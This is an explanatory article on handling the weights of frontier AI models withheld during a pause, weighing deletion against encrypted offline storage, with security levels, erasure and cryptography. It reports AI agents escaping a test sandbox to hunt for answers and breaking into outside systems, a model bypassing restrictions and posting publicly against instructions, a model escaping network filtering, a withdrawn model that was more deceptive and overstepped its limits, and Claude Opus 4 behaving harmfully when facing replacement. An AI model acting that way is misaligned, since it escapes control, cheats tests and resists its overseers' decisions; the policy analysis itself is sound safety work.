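# Deleting, encrypting or placing in custody a frontier AI model withheld during a pause

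## What a withheld model is and what has been done with such models

A withheld model is a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer, or a government, has decided not to release or use for now. The decision matters most for frontier models, which match or exceed the best systems of their day. In a pause, one or more developers stop training or releasing more capable models for a time, whether by choice, by law or by agreement. Developers or governments must still decide what to do with the model files that developers already have. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough suitable chips could run the model.

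OpenAI had to decide what to do with a withheld model several times in 2026. It locked away one research model, held another back for a few weeks before releasing it, and shelved a third. It has said little publicly about where the weights went. Hardly anyone has written about how to make this decision, so much of the argument relies on policy documents written for other purposes, analogies with other dangerous materials, and illustrative calculations.

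### The files

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. In the first phase, the developer's computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of fragments. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the computers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

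During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different points. A crashed run can resume from a checkpoint, and researchers build new variants from them. One "model" is therefore often a set of related files stored in several places. Making a model also requires an architecture (the design that fixes how the weights combine), training code and training data.

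A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A single drive for a home computer can hold that, and a ten-gigabit network link can move it in under half an hour. A checkpoint from which training can resume takes several times as much space, because it also stores running averages for each weight. A trillion is a round number, but the order of magnitude is right. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, also put frontier models in the terabytes. It considered this size an advantage for defenders, since a transfer that large is easier to notice and block than the theft of a short document.

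Producing those two terabytes is the expensive part. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023, and anyone who wants to reproduce such weights independently also needs the data and the algorithmic know-how. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights themselves, and computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Copying the weights costs next to nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The owner also cannot undo a leak. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

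The weights are also the part of a model that a developer can realistically lock up. Many engineers have to know the architecture and can take that knowledge with them when they leave, and much of the training data comes from public sources.

### RAND's five security levels

How safe a stored model is depends on who tries to steal it. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attacking operations into five classes of increasing ability. For each class, they defined a security level, from SL1 to SL5, at which a system should be able to stop attacks of that class. They also listed the minimum measures they thought each level requires.

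| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack many targets at random | Best-effort encryption, access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, keys in a key management system, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and the developer's own disgruntled staff | Central storage on dedicated devices, access only through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
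| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind they can mount more than 100 times a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely separate network, keys with no recovery route, eight independent layers |

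The experts largely agreed about the lower levels of this scale but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everybody out, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

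RAND wrote its security levels for models in training, research, internal use, public service over the internet and installation at a customer's site. It did not consider long-term storage of a model that nobody runs. A withheld model has no customers, so its owner can isolate it further than a commercial model, which has to stay online. At SL5, weights outside production use sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. This is a heavy burden for a company whose researchers need the model every day, but a much lighter one for a company that has put the model away. Isolation alone does not make storage safe, because the 38 methods of attack that RAND lists also include bribery, extortion and armed break-ins.

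### The research model that OpenAI locked away in July

According to OpenAI, AI agents running on several of its models used flaws in shared software to escape an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into outside systems, including parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability and were looking for its solutions. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

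On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. The journalist Forlini (2026) thought this could mean that OpenAI had slowed or stopped research in the area, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the prototype's family of models was shut down and the weights were locked down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found another checkpoint from the same family, which was getting little traffic, and shut that down too. It moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began rekeying them, which ordinarily means encrypting them again so that the old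 keys no longer work.

That last discovery came six days after the reported lockdown and a day after the public announcement. OpenAI had strong reason to be thorough, and outside security experts were already working on the case, but it still missed a live checkpoint at first. RAND's list of attack methods includes finding an additional, less secure copy of the weights, which lets a thief bypass the main defences. An overlooked copy would also survive an attempt to delete the model.

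OpenAI did not explain the rekeying, but its report contains a plausible reason. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had obtained access tokens for the company's cloud service for managing secrets, where organisations commonly keep encryption keys. It is not publicly known whether the service held keys to any model weights. If it did, encryption under those keys would have given little protection until someone changed them.

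The prototype almost certainly still exists, encrypted and under OpenAI's control. "Restricted storage" does not necessarily mean offline storage, and OpenAI has not said whether the machines that hold the checkpoints connect to a network. It also has not said how many people can access the keys, whether old backups contain more copies, whether the rekeying is complete, or where the arrangement falls on RAND's scale. The report sets conditions for switching models back on case by case, with restricted environments, monitoring and review, which suggests that OpenAI did not expect to destroy the files.

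At least one withdrawn model has been returned to use. IT Brief UK reported that another internal OpenAI model kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier systems tended to stop. It was told to report a result only on the company's Slack, but it followed a benchmark's public instructions and posted the result publicly. OpenAI cut off access and studied the incidents. Because it still had the weights, it could then train the model further to behave over long tasks, rebuild parts of its monitoring and return the model to limited use.

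### Astra, held back in August and released in September

On 7 August OpenAI announced that, based on test results, it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties safeguards to levels of danger. A model at that threshold can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had told the White House that it would delay the release. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

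OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the company's new controls and said that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days later, described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to move into more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment research. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety, and that the framework had committed it to do so once a model crossed the threshold.

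In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating, and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after that statement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the measures that protected Astra and similar models during development, so the protection covered saved stages of training as well as the finished product.

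Astra was a withheld model for less than four weeks. Deleting it would have made no sense for such a short pause, because the company expected to fix its safeguards and carry on, and a paused run can continue only from saved weights. The case is little evidence of what a developer would do with a model it had to withhold for years. Astra's weights are now in commercial use. Encryption protects the stored copies, but the chips serving users must use decrypted weights.

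### The models that OpenAI dropped in September

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It told reporters that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as the technology develops (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI halts AI training over rouge agents*, 2026).

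The model involved will not resume training, and OpenAI plans a new run with better alignment. This is the closest public case to a decision to remake a model and abandon the old one. Abandoning a run doesn't require deleting its checkpoints, though, and OpenAI has not said what it did with them. They may still be in the same storage, and they may be useful to researchers studying how the behaviour arose.

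GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a finished model that its developer chose not to release. Its launch had been due in October, and people expected a major improvement on tasks done without human assistance (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI cancelled the launch in late September. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and that, compared with its predecessors, it was more prone to deception and more often overstepped its limits to complete a task. Jackson agreed with the decision but objected to a private company being the one to make it.

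OpenAI announced only a decision about release, but headlines said it had cancelled or scrapped the model, which could suggest that the weights were deleted. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A model that fell just short would be a good starting point for a corrected version, so OpenAI has an obvious motive to keep the weights, though this is an inference from its interests. The public does not know whether OpenAI deleted them, gave them the same treatment as the July prototype or left them on its ordinary research systems, or whether its staff still use the model.

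### The options and what they trade off

A developer that withholds a model could delete the weights and retrain later if it wants the model back. Anthropic once promised to delete weights in certain circumstances. The developer could instead keep an encrypted copy offline. If the developer or others do not trust it with the key, it could divide the key among several parties so that a set number of them must cooperate to decrypt the weights, or it could give the weights to a government or an international body. It could also encrypt the weights so that they can be decrypted only at a set time or once some condition is met.

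The main tradeoff among these options is between the risk of theft and the cost of retraining the model. Complete deletion leaves nothing to steal, but the developer would have to pay for the full retraining if it changed its mind. Keeping a copy avoids that cost but leaves some chance that the copy leaks.

Let *p* be the probability that someone steals the stored copy during the pause and *H* the harm that would follow. Let *q* be the probability that the developer will later have good reason to use the model, and *C* the cost of retraining it, including the cost of delay. As a crude rule, deletion is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than *q* × *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would do $100 billion of harm, that retraining would cost $500 million and that there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will have good reason to use the model. The expected cost of deletion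 is then $250 million. If the chance of theft is 1 per cent, the expected harm from keeping the model is $1 billion, so the developer should delete it. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $100 million, so the developer should keep it.

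## The case for deleting the weights

Once the weights no longer exist, nobody can steal, leak or seize them, and no AI system can copy them to another machine. Deletion has to succeed only once, whereas every way of keeping a withheld model relies on locks, guards and trustworthy staff for as long as the pause lasts.

This matters more in a long pause. In the example above, the developer should keep the model if the total chance of theft is 0.1 per cent. But if that is the chance in each year, and the developer expects the pause to last three years, the total chance is about 0.3 per cent. The expected harm is then about $300 million, more than the $250 million expected cost of deletion, so the developer should delete the model. This calculation assumes that a theft would do as much harm in the third year as in the first, which is roughly right if every frontier developer has paused. If only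 one has, its competitors will probably build models with the same abilities before long, and a thief would gain less and less from the old one.

Anthropic (2023) distinguished deployment risks from containment risks in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that sets safeguards according to what its models can do. Deployment risks come from people using a model, while containment risks come from merely possessing one. Someone might steal the model and use it to make weapons of mass destruction, or it might escape while the company's own staff are working with it. A developer that withholds a model from the public avoids most of the deployment risk, but some containment risk remains as long as it has the files.

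People with a lawful claim to the weights can be a danger too. Over several years, a company may get new managers or owners, and a government may demand the weights. Any of them could decide to run a model that the original managers thought too dangerous to use.

### The promise that Anthropic made and dropped

Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer that has publicly promised to delete a model it could not protect. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained the promise, which applied if a model needed "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards before the company had them ready. The ASL-3 security standard aimed to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the weights from stealing them. It did not cover state hackers who specifically targeted Anthropic, or employees who could get access to the systems that handled the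 weights.

Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance and were quicker to set up, such as storing the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network that met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve such measures. They would share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic promised that "we will delete model weights". It said such restrictions "should rarely be necessary" because interim protections were available. Until it met the standard, it would not train another model of comparable or greater ability.

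The clause applied only to models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not yet written the standard for the next level, at which it would have to protect the weights from governments. Read literally, the clause required Anthropic to delete a model that it could not protect from criminals, but left open what to do with one that it could not protect from a foreign intelligence service. It also did not specify which copies counted, how staff should erase them or who would check.

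Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* initially made deletion an option. Under the 2023 version, if a model overshot a safety level during training, staff would immediately lock down the weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether the danger "merits deletion of the weights". By version 2.0, in October 2024, the option had become a promise. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, so it probably never came close to deleting a model under that promise.

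Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains no commitment to delete weights under any circumstances. Neither its changelog nor Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite mentions the removal.

The reasons Anthropic did give are about pausing. It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate in the United States was hostile to regulation, and that a company might be unable to meet the higher security requirements alone.

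Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without a pause that might last years or restrictions with much the same effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

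A deletion rule would create the same pressure. If a bad test result meant deleting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, employees would have a motive to judge the result ambiguous.

The argument about competitors is weaker against deletion than against pausing. If other companies have equally dangerous models with worse protection, a thief will go to them, and Anthropic would achieve little by deleting its own. But if Anthropic's model is well ahead of the rest, deleting it removes a danger that no other company is creating. In a pause that binds every frontier developer, nobody falls behind by stopping, but a developer that deleted its model would restart from a worse position than competitors that had kept theirs. That is a reason for an agreement to treat all developers alike.

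Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the rewrite kept Anthropic's existing protections but dropped its commitment to pause and weakened its commitments on future security. For instance, protection against theft by states became a recommendation to the whole industry. They disliked the change at first but came to support it, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment that a company won't follow. The same reasoning could apply to the deletion clause, although Anthropic has not argued this.

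In version 3.4, Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In other situations, it would "strongly consider pausing". Anthropic does not say what it would do with the weights of models it had already trained.

### Häggström's argument against promising to keep a model

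When Anthropic dropped the deletion clause, it had already committed, in November 2025, to preserving the weights of all models that it releases or uses significantly in-house. In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepted that there was a considerable case for this but thought Anthropic should not have made the commitment.

Häggström argues that safety testing is too weak to rely on. A capable model may hide what it can do, and since GPT-4 in 2023 people have become used to finding new abilities in models months after release. If a model already in wide use turned out to be extremely dangerous, for example because it could help build biological weapons or improve itself, Anthropic would have to shut it down very quickly. If the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights might be "unacceptably reckless", since an outsider could steal them, or the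 model or a related model could copy them out. Häggström thinks Anthropic should then break its promise to keep the weights. He also believes this situation is plausible enough that Anthropic should never have made the promise.

One reader replied that Anthropic could keep such a model, as laboratories keep smallpox, in case researchers needed to study how it had become misaligned. The weights would be etched on quartz glass, encrypted with a difficult key and buried under heavy stone. Häggström agreed that this might make sense in some circumstances, but said Anthropic would have to weigh the opportunity to study the model against the risk that someone would steal it, decrypt it and cause a global catastrophe. He objected to promising in advance to preserve the weights, because the promise would distort that judgement.

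The reader's proposal addresses part of Häggström's worry. A model that nobody runs cannot copy itself, and other AI systems cannot reach a disconnected drive. Agents obtained OpenAI's access tokens in July, which shows that a networked drive would be less safe. Burying the drive gives less protection against human thieves and bribed staff, and none against a future owner with the right to dig it up.

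Another reader suggested letting safety researchers study the model in a high-security offline facility, then permanently deleting it on a fixed date. If the chance of theft is 0.1 per cent a year, a two-year limit keeps the total risk to about 0.2 per cent, which in the earlier example is low enough to justify keeping the model. But somebody has to carry out the deletion on that date, and the researchers may well ask for more time.

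Häggström's objection to promises made in advance applies equally to the clause that Anthropic dropped, since a duty to delete would distort the judgement as much as a duty to preserve. But a distortion towards deletion has some merit, because the people deciding would work for a company that had just spent a fortune on the model, and they would lean towards keeping it even without a promise to preserve it.

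### How to erase a model

Ordinary deletion usually removes only the computer's record of where a file is. The data stay on the drive until other data replace them, and recovery software can often bring them back. In its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore uses a stricter concept, sanitization, which means making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. How thorough the developer must be depends on who might try to recover the data. For a dangerous frontier model, the developer should assume that a well-equipped state laboratory will try.

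The developer first has to find every copy. Besides the checkpoints and their variants, there may be compressed versions that are cheaper to run, backups, and copies held by cloud providers or outside testers. It is easy to miss one, as OpenAI did in July. A developer with 100 saved checkpoints of ten terabytes each would also have a petabyte to erase, not counting backups.

The current edition of the NIST guidelines, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), replaced one from 2014. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises its three grades of sanitization:

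- **Clear** means overwriting the storage that users can reach, which defeats casual attempts at recovery.
- **Purge** means using stronger techniques, such as a drive's built-in erase functions or the destruction of an encryption key, to defeat a sophisticated laboratory.
- **Destroy** means shredding or burning the drive so that nobody can use it again.

Overwriting works well on magnetic disks but is slow. At 250 megabytes a second, a 20-terabyte disk takes about 22 hours, though staff can overwrite many disks at once. Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state drives, which spread data around their memory chips to even out wear and hold spare capacity that the computer cannot address. Old data can survive in that spare capacity, so staff must use the drive's own erase command and trust that the manufacturer built it properly. The new edition, NIST (2025), deals with that question of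 trust. For the details of most techniques, it now refers organisations to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, to specifications from the National Security Agency, or to a standard they have approved themselves.

Shredding is the most certain way to delete weights from a drive that the developer owns and can find. A company that rents storage from a cloud provider usually doesn't know which drives hold its files, and can't shred a drive that other customers may be using.

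Cryptographic erasure avoids much of this work. If the developer has encrypted the weights, it can destroy every copy of the key and leave the encrypted files where they are. A typical strong key is 256 bits long, so the developer has to destroy 32 bytes rather than a petabyte. There are about 10^77 possible keys, and a trillion computers each trying a trillion keys a second would need around 10^45 years to find the right one. The method also works on copies of the weights that the developer has forgotten about, as long as they are encrypted under the same key.

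Destroying the key works this well only if the developer encrypted the weights from the start. If it stored them unencrypted during training and encrypted them only after deciding to withhold the model, unencrypted remnants may survive on any drive that ever held a checkpoint. Destroying the key does nothing to those remnants, so the developer would still have to find the drives, overwrite them and shred them. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints during development, which would have made that model much easier to erase than one encrypted after an incident.

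Early encryption still leaves some gaps. While a model is running, a crash report or temporary file can save part of its decrypted weights to a local drive. If the developer has changed keys, as OpenAI began to do for the July prototype, the old key may still open a forgotten copy, so the developer has to destroy the old key too. Keys also have backups, sometimes with an outside company. NIST expanded its guidance on these points, including how to wipe keys and when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages. Cloud key services often wait days or weeks before destroying a key, in case the customer has made a mistake. That delay would be a serious problem in the emergency that Häggström describes.

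Cryptographic erasure also leaves the encrypted files intact, and they could become readable if someone discovers a flaw in the encryption years later. A cautious developer would therefore combine the methods. It would immediately stop every machine running the model and destroy the keys, then spend the following weeks erasing the drives and shredding those that had ever held unencrypted weights.

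## The case for the developer keeping an encrypted copy offline

Deleting a withheld model is irreversible, because retraining would at best produce a similar one. Storing the model gives the developer time to find out how dangerous it is before deciding whether to delete it.

The danger may prove smaller than the developer feared, or safeguards may catch up with it, as they did within weeks for Astra.

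Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its tests have overstated a model's danger, and that a year of further work would settle the question. Suppose also that a theft would do $100 billion of harm if the model is dangerous and none if it is safe. If it is safe, the developer would want to use it, and would have to spend $500 million retraining it if it had been deleted. Deleting the model now therefore has an expected cost of $250 million. Keeping it for a year with a 0.1 per cent chance of theft has an expected cost of $50 million, and the developer can still delete it if it proves dangerous. Immediate deletion is better only if the chance of theft during the year is above 0.5 per cent. This assumes that the developer would delete a model that proved dangerous, although by then its managers might have found new reasons to keep it.

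The developer is also a convenient custodian. Its staff know which files make up the model and have the software to run it. Giving the files to anyone else would require another transfer, during which someone could copy them, and more people would know where they are. The developer can start at once, without a treaty or a new institution. The storage media are cheap, so most of the cost is for the vault and its guards.

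### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promised to keep the weights of every model that the company releases publicly, and of every model "deployed for significant internal use" from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company does. Anthropic gave four reasons:

- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
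- Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones.
- Some Claude models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but behaved worse when the testers left it none. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less troubling if it handles retirement differently.
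- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic called this the most speculative reason.

The first reason hardly applies to a model that nobody outside the company has used. The second applies strongly, because a model that behaved dangerously may be the one that safety researchers most want to examine. The third applies less directly, because a model in a vault cannot resist anything. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that future models will know how developers treated earlier ones and will consider this when deciding how to act. Häggström objects that if a developer must choose its policies to avoid provoking an AI into dangerous behaviour, it should never have built and deployed that AI.

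Anthropic's promise to keep model weights probably does not cover a model that it withholds before anyone has used it for ordinary work. Anthropic did not define "significant internal use", but "deployed" suggests work rather than safety tests. The clause on internal use can cover a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's researchers used to look for flaws in encryption while it was still unavailable to the general public. But Anthropic could lock a model away after its first bad test result and delete the weights without breaking the promise, so the promise is weakest for the models that the company finds most alarming at the start.

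Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first retirement under the full process. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it kept the model available to paying users and, on request, to developers. By the end of November, Anthropic had retired seven more models. Its *Model deprecations* page still includes the commitment to preserve model weights and the hope of making past models publicly available again. Keeping old weights for years is thus normal practice at Anthropic, but it had already judged these models safe enough to sell. The commitment also does not require offline storage, so Anthropic could meet it by leaving the weights on a networked server.

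### The moral argument for storage

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman argued that society may owe something to AI systems that it restricts for public safety, if those systems have interests. Society may be unable to compensate them while the danger lasts, but if developers preserve copies of early systems, a safer and better-informed society could do so later. By storing a copy, a developer can therefore shut down a dangerous model now and still leave open the possibility of treating it fairly in the future.

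A developer that thinks there is only a small chance that today's models are conscious can still prefer to keep an encrypted copy, because it can reverse that choice later. Even Häggström agrees that some precaution about the welfare of models is warranted.

The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, supports archiving weights, but not for the model's sake. He describes current models as collections of numbers that keep no memory between uses and that companies start and stop a billion times a day. If stopping a running copy harms nobody, it is hard to see why erasing the file would. Someone who takes the welfare of models seriously might reply that each conversation matters separately, but stored weights do not preserve conversations. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes a wish for one conversation to continue from a wish for the model to survive.

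Preservation could also be bad for the model. A thief could retrain a stolen copy to behave in ways the original would have rejected, or run it in conditions nobody would want for a being with interests. Anyone who wants to keep the weights for the model's sake therefore has a reason to want them very well secured.

When Anthropic called its promise "small and low-cost", it was mainly referring to models it had already released, and theft of an outdated commercial model would do limited harm. A dangerous withheld model costs just as little to store, but the expected harm from theft was $50 million a year in the example above. The developer would have to weigh that sum against a small chance that the model has interests, and nobody has a good way to compare the two.

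### How to put a model into offline storage

No developer appears to have published a procedure for storing a withheld model offline. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists controls for the weights of models in service: encrypting them, using encryption built into the hardware, limiting access to authorised staff, and keeping the weights on secure servers rather than local devices. The last control is poorly suited to a withheld model. A tape or drive in a safe is out of reach of hackers, but it is easier to carry out of the building than a server, so its security depends more on guards and locks. The following steps adapt ordinary practice for archives and encryption keys.

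1. Staff stop the model and move its files to a machine that they will never connect to a network again. The files should include the code needed to run the model, because weights without it may be useless ten years later. The machine generates a random 256-bit key and encrypts everything with it. It also calculates a fingerprint of the encrypted file, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
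2. Staff write the encrypted file to several media of at least two types, such as tape and solid-state drives, and keep them at two or more sites. They decrypt each copy once on the isolated machine to check that it works. Only then do they erase every other copy of the model, including old checkpoints and backups. If they skip this step, they have merely added another copy for someone to steal.
3. They store the key at different sites from the media, on at least two small hardware devices. They never put it in a cloud key service. Losing every copy of the key would amount to deleting the model, while keeping many copies would make theft easier. Dividing the key into shares eases this problem and can also bring in people from outside the company.
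4. Two people must be present whenever anyone opens a vault. Each has a different lock or code, and they should work in different departments, so that no single manager can give orders to both.
5. Staff test the media every year. They can recalculate the fingerprint of the encrypted file without the key, so a routine test never exposes the weights. They test the key separately, on a small file with harmless contents. Solid-state drives can lose data after a few years without power, and manufacturers eventually stop making drives that read old tapes, so staff should copy the archive to new media every five years or so and shred the old ones.
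6. Staff record every visit, test and transfer, with the names of those present and the numbers of the seals they broke and replaced. Someone outside the storage team keeps the record and compares it with the contents of the vault.

A vault protects only the copies that staff put into it, so a stray copy, like the checkpoint OpenAI at first overlooked in July, could defeat all these precautions.

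### Threats that remain

Offline storage stops attackers who rely on network access, including most criminal hackers and any AI agent that escapes control on the company's systems. It also makes casual use harder, because a researcher who wants to run one more experiment has to persuade two custodians and wait while they fetch the storage media and the key. Encryption means that someone who steals a tape without the key can't read the file.

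Insiders are harder to guard against. The two custodians might collude for money, or because they think the company was wrong to withhold the model. A criminal group could threaten their families. Under the two-person rule, an attacker has to corrupt more people, but still only a few. The record of visits helps only if someone reads it promptly.

Encryption also gives little protection against seizure by a government, which could send police or soldiers to take the storage media and order the company to hand over the key. Because the company controls both, it could make compliance impossible only by destroying the key. It might not have time to do that, and doing so after receiving an order could be a crime.

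If an intruder copied the weights during training, that copy remains readable even after the developer encrypts its own. The developer should therefore search its network records for large transfers before it assumes that its offline copy is the only one. If it finds that someone has already taken the weights, both storage and deletion lose much of their value as protection against theft.

The company may change its mind. Its managers control the storage media, the key and the rules for using them, so they can restore the model within days if a competitor pulls ahead. A promise to keep a model offline could be as short-lived as Anthropic's promise to delete models, which lasted sixteen months.

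A sale or bankruptcy could have the same result. A buyer might acquire the weights with everything else, and an administrator trying to repay creditors would see them as a valuable asset. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests that Anthropic could arrange for others to preserve them until they are safe to release. A developer that stores a dangerous model needs such a plan even more, and should include in it who may decide to use or delete the model.

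### How long the encryption must hold

A thief who copies the encrypted file can keep it until someone finds a flaw in the encryption or builds a computer that can break it. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* warns that sensitive data with a long life may be vulnerable to this tactic, known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The developer can't protect the stolen copy by later encrypting its own with a better method.

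The encryption therefore has to last as long as the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, which may be longer than the pause. If a pause lasts three years and developers take two more years to release models that make the old one harmless, the encryption has to hold for five years. If a worldwide pause lasts thirty years, the encryption has to hold for at least that long.

How likely that is depends on the type of encryption. A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The most widely used is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), whose strongest version, AES-256, has a 256-bit key. Public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves use one key to encrypt and a different one to decrypt, so people can send each other secrets without first sharing a key. These methods are too slow for terabytes of data, so systems commonly encrypt the data with AES and use a public-key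 method to protect the AES key. A thief who has both the encrypted file and the protected key can attack whichever is weaker.

A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, because Shor's algorithm quickly solves the mathematical problems they rely on. NIST reports estimates that such a machine will arrive anywhere from 2030 to more than 30 years from now. Regenscheid (2026), presenting for NIST, set out a proposed timetable that would discourage the use of RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of security would remain approved.

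The best known quantum attack on AES is far weaker. Grover's algorithm can search 2^128 keys in roughly 2^64 steps, but those steps must run one after another. Splitting the search among many machines loses much of the advantage, so 65,536 machines finish only 256 times faster than one. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Valsorda calculates that an attack on AES-128 would need about 140 trillion quantum computers, even if they were fast and ran without error for ten years. One such machine could complete an attack on a common type of elliptic curve in minutes. On the same reasoning, AES-256 would require about 2^128 times as many machines as AES-128.

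AES-256 is slightly slower than AES-128, but the difference doesn't matter in practice for a file that staff encrypt once. Valsorda thinks 128-bit keys are enough and objects to replacing them across the internet because the work would distract from more urgent changes, but a new archive has no existing keys to replace.

These estimates assume that nobody finds a better attack, but AI systems have begun to find such attacks on some methods. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview and one researcher needed about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a serious weakness in HAWK, which experts had reviewed for two years as a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes how a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics makes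 the search for a secret key much smaller. For the smallest version, the work fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) notes that a larger version designed for 128 bits of security now has at most 108, and perhaps as few as 81. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*).

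HAWK is a signature scheme, which proves who signed a message but does not encrypt anything, so breaking it would not reveal stored weights. The HAWK result still shows how quickly a margin of safety can shrink, even after years of expert review. A November result from the AI company MiniMax is closer to the storage problem. Its internal model took seconds to break LOCKER and ROLLO-I, two former NIST candidates for protecting shared secrets. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at both companies had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement did not name the affected methods, but they are probably older public-key methods, because the companies urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards that replace them.

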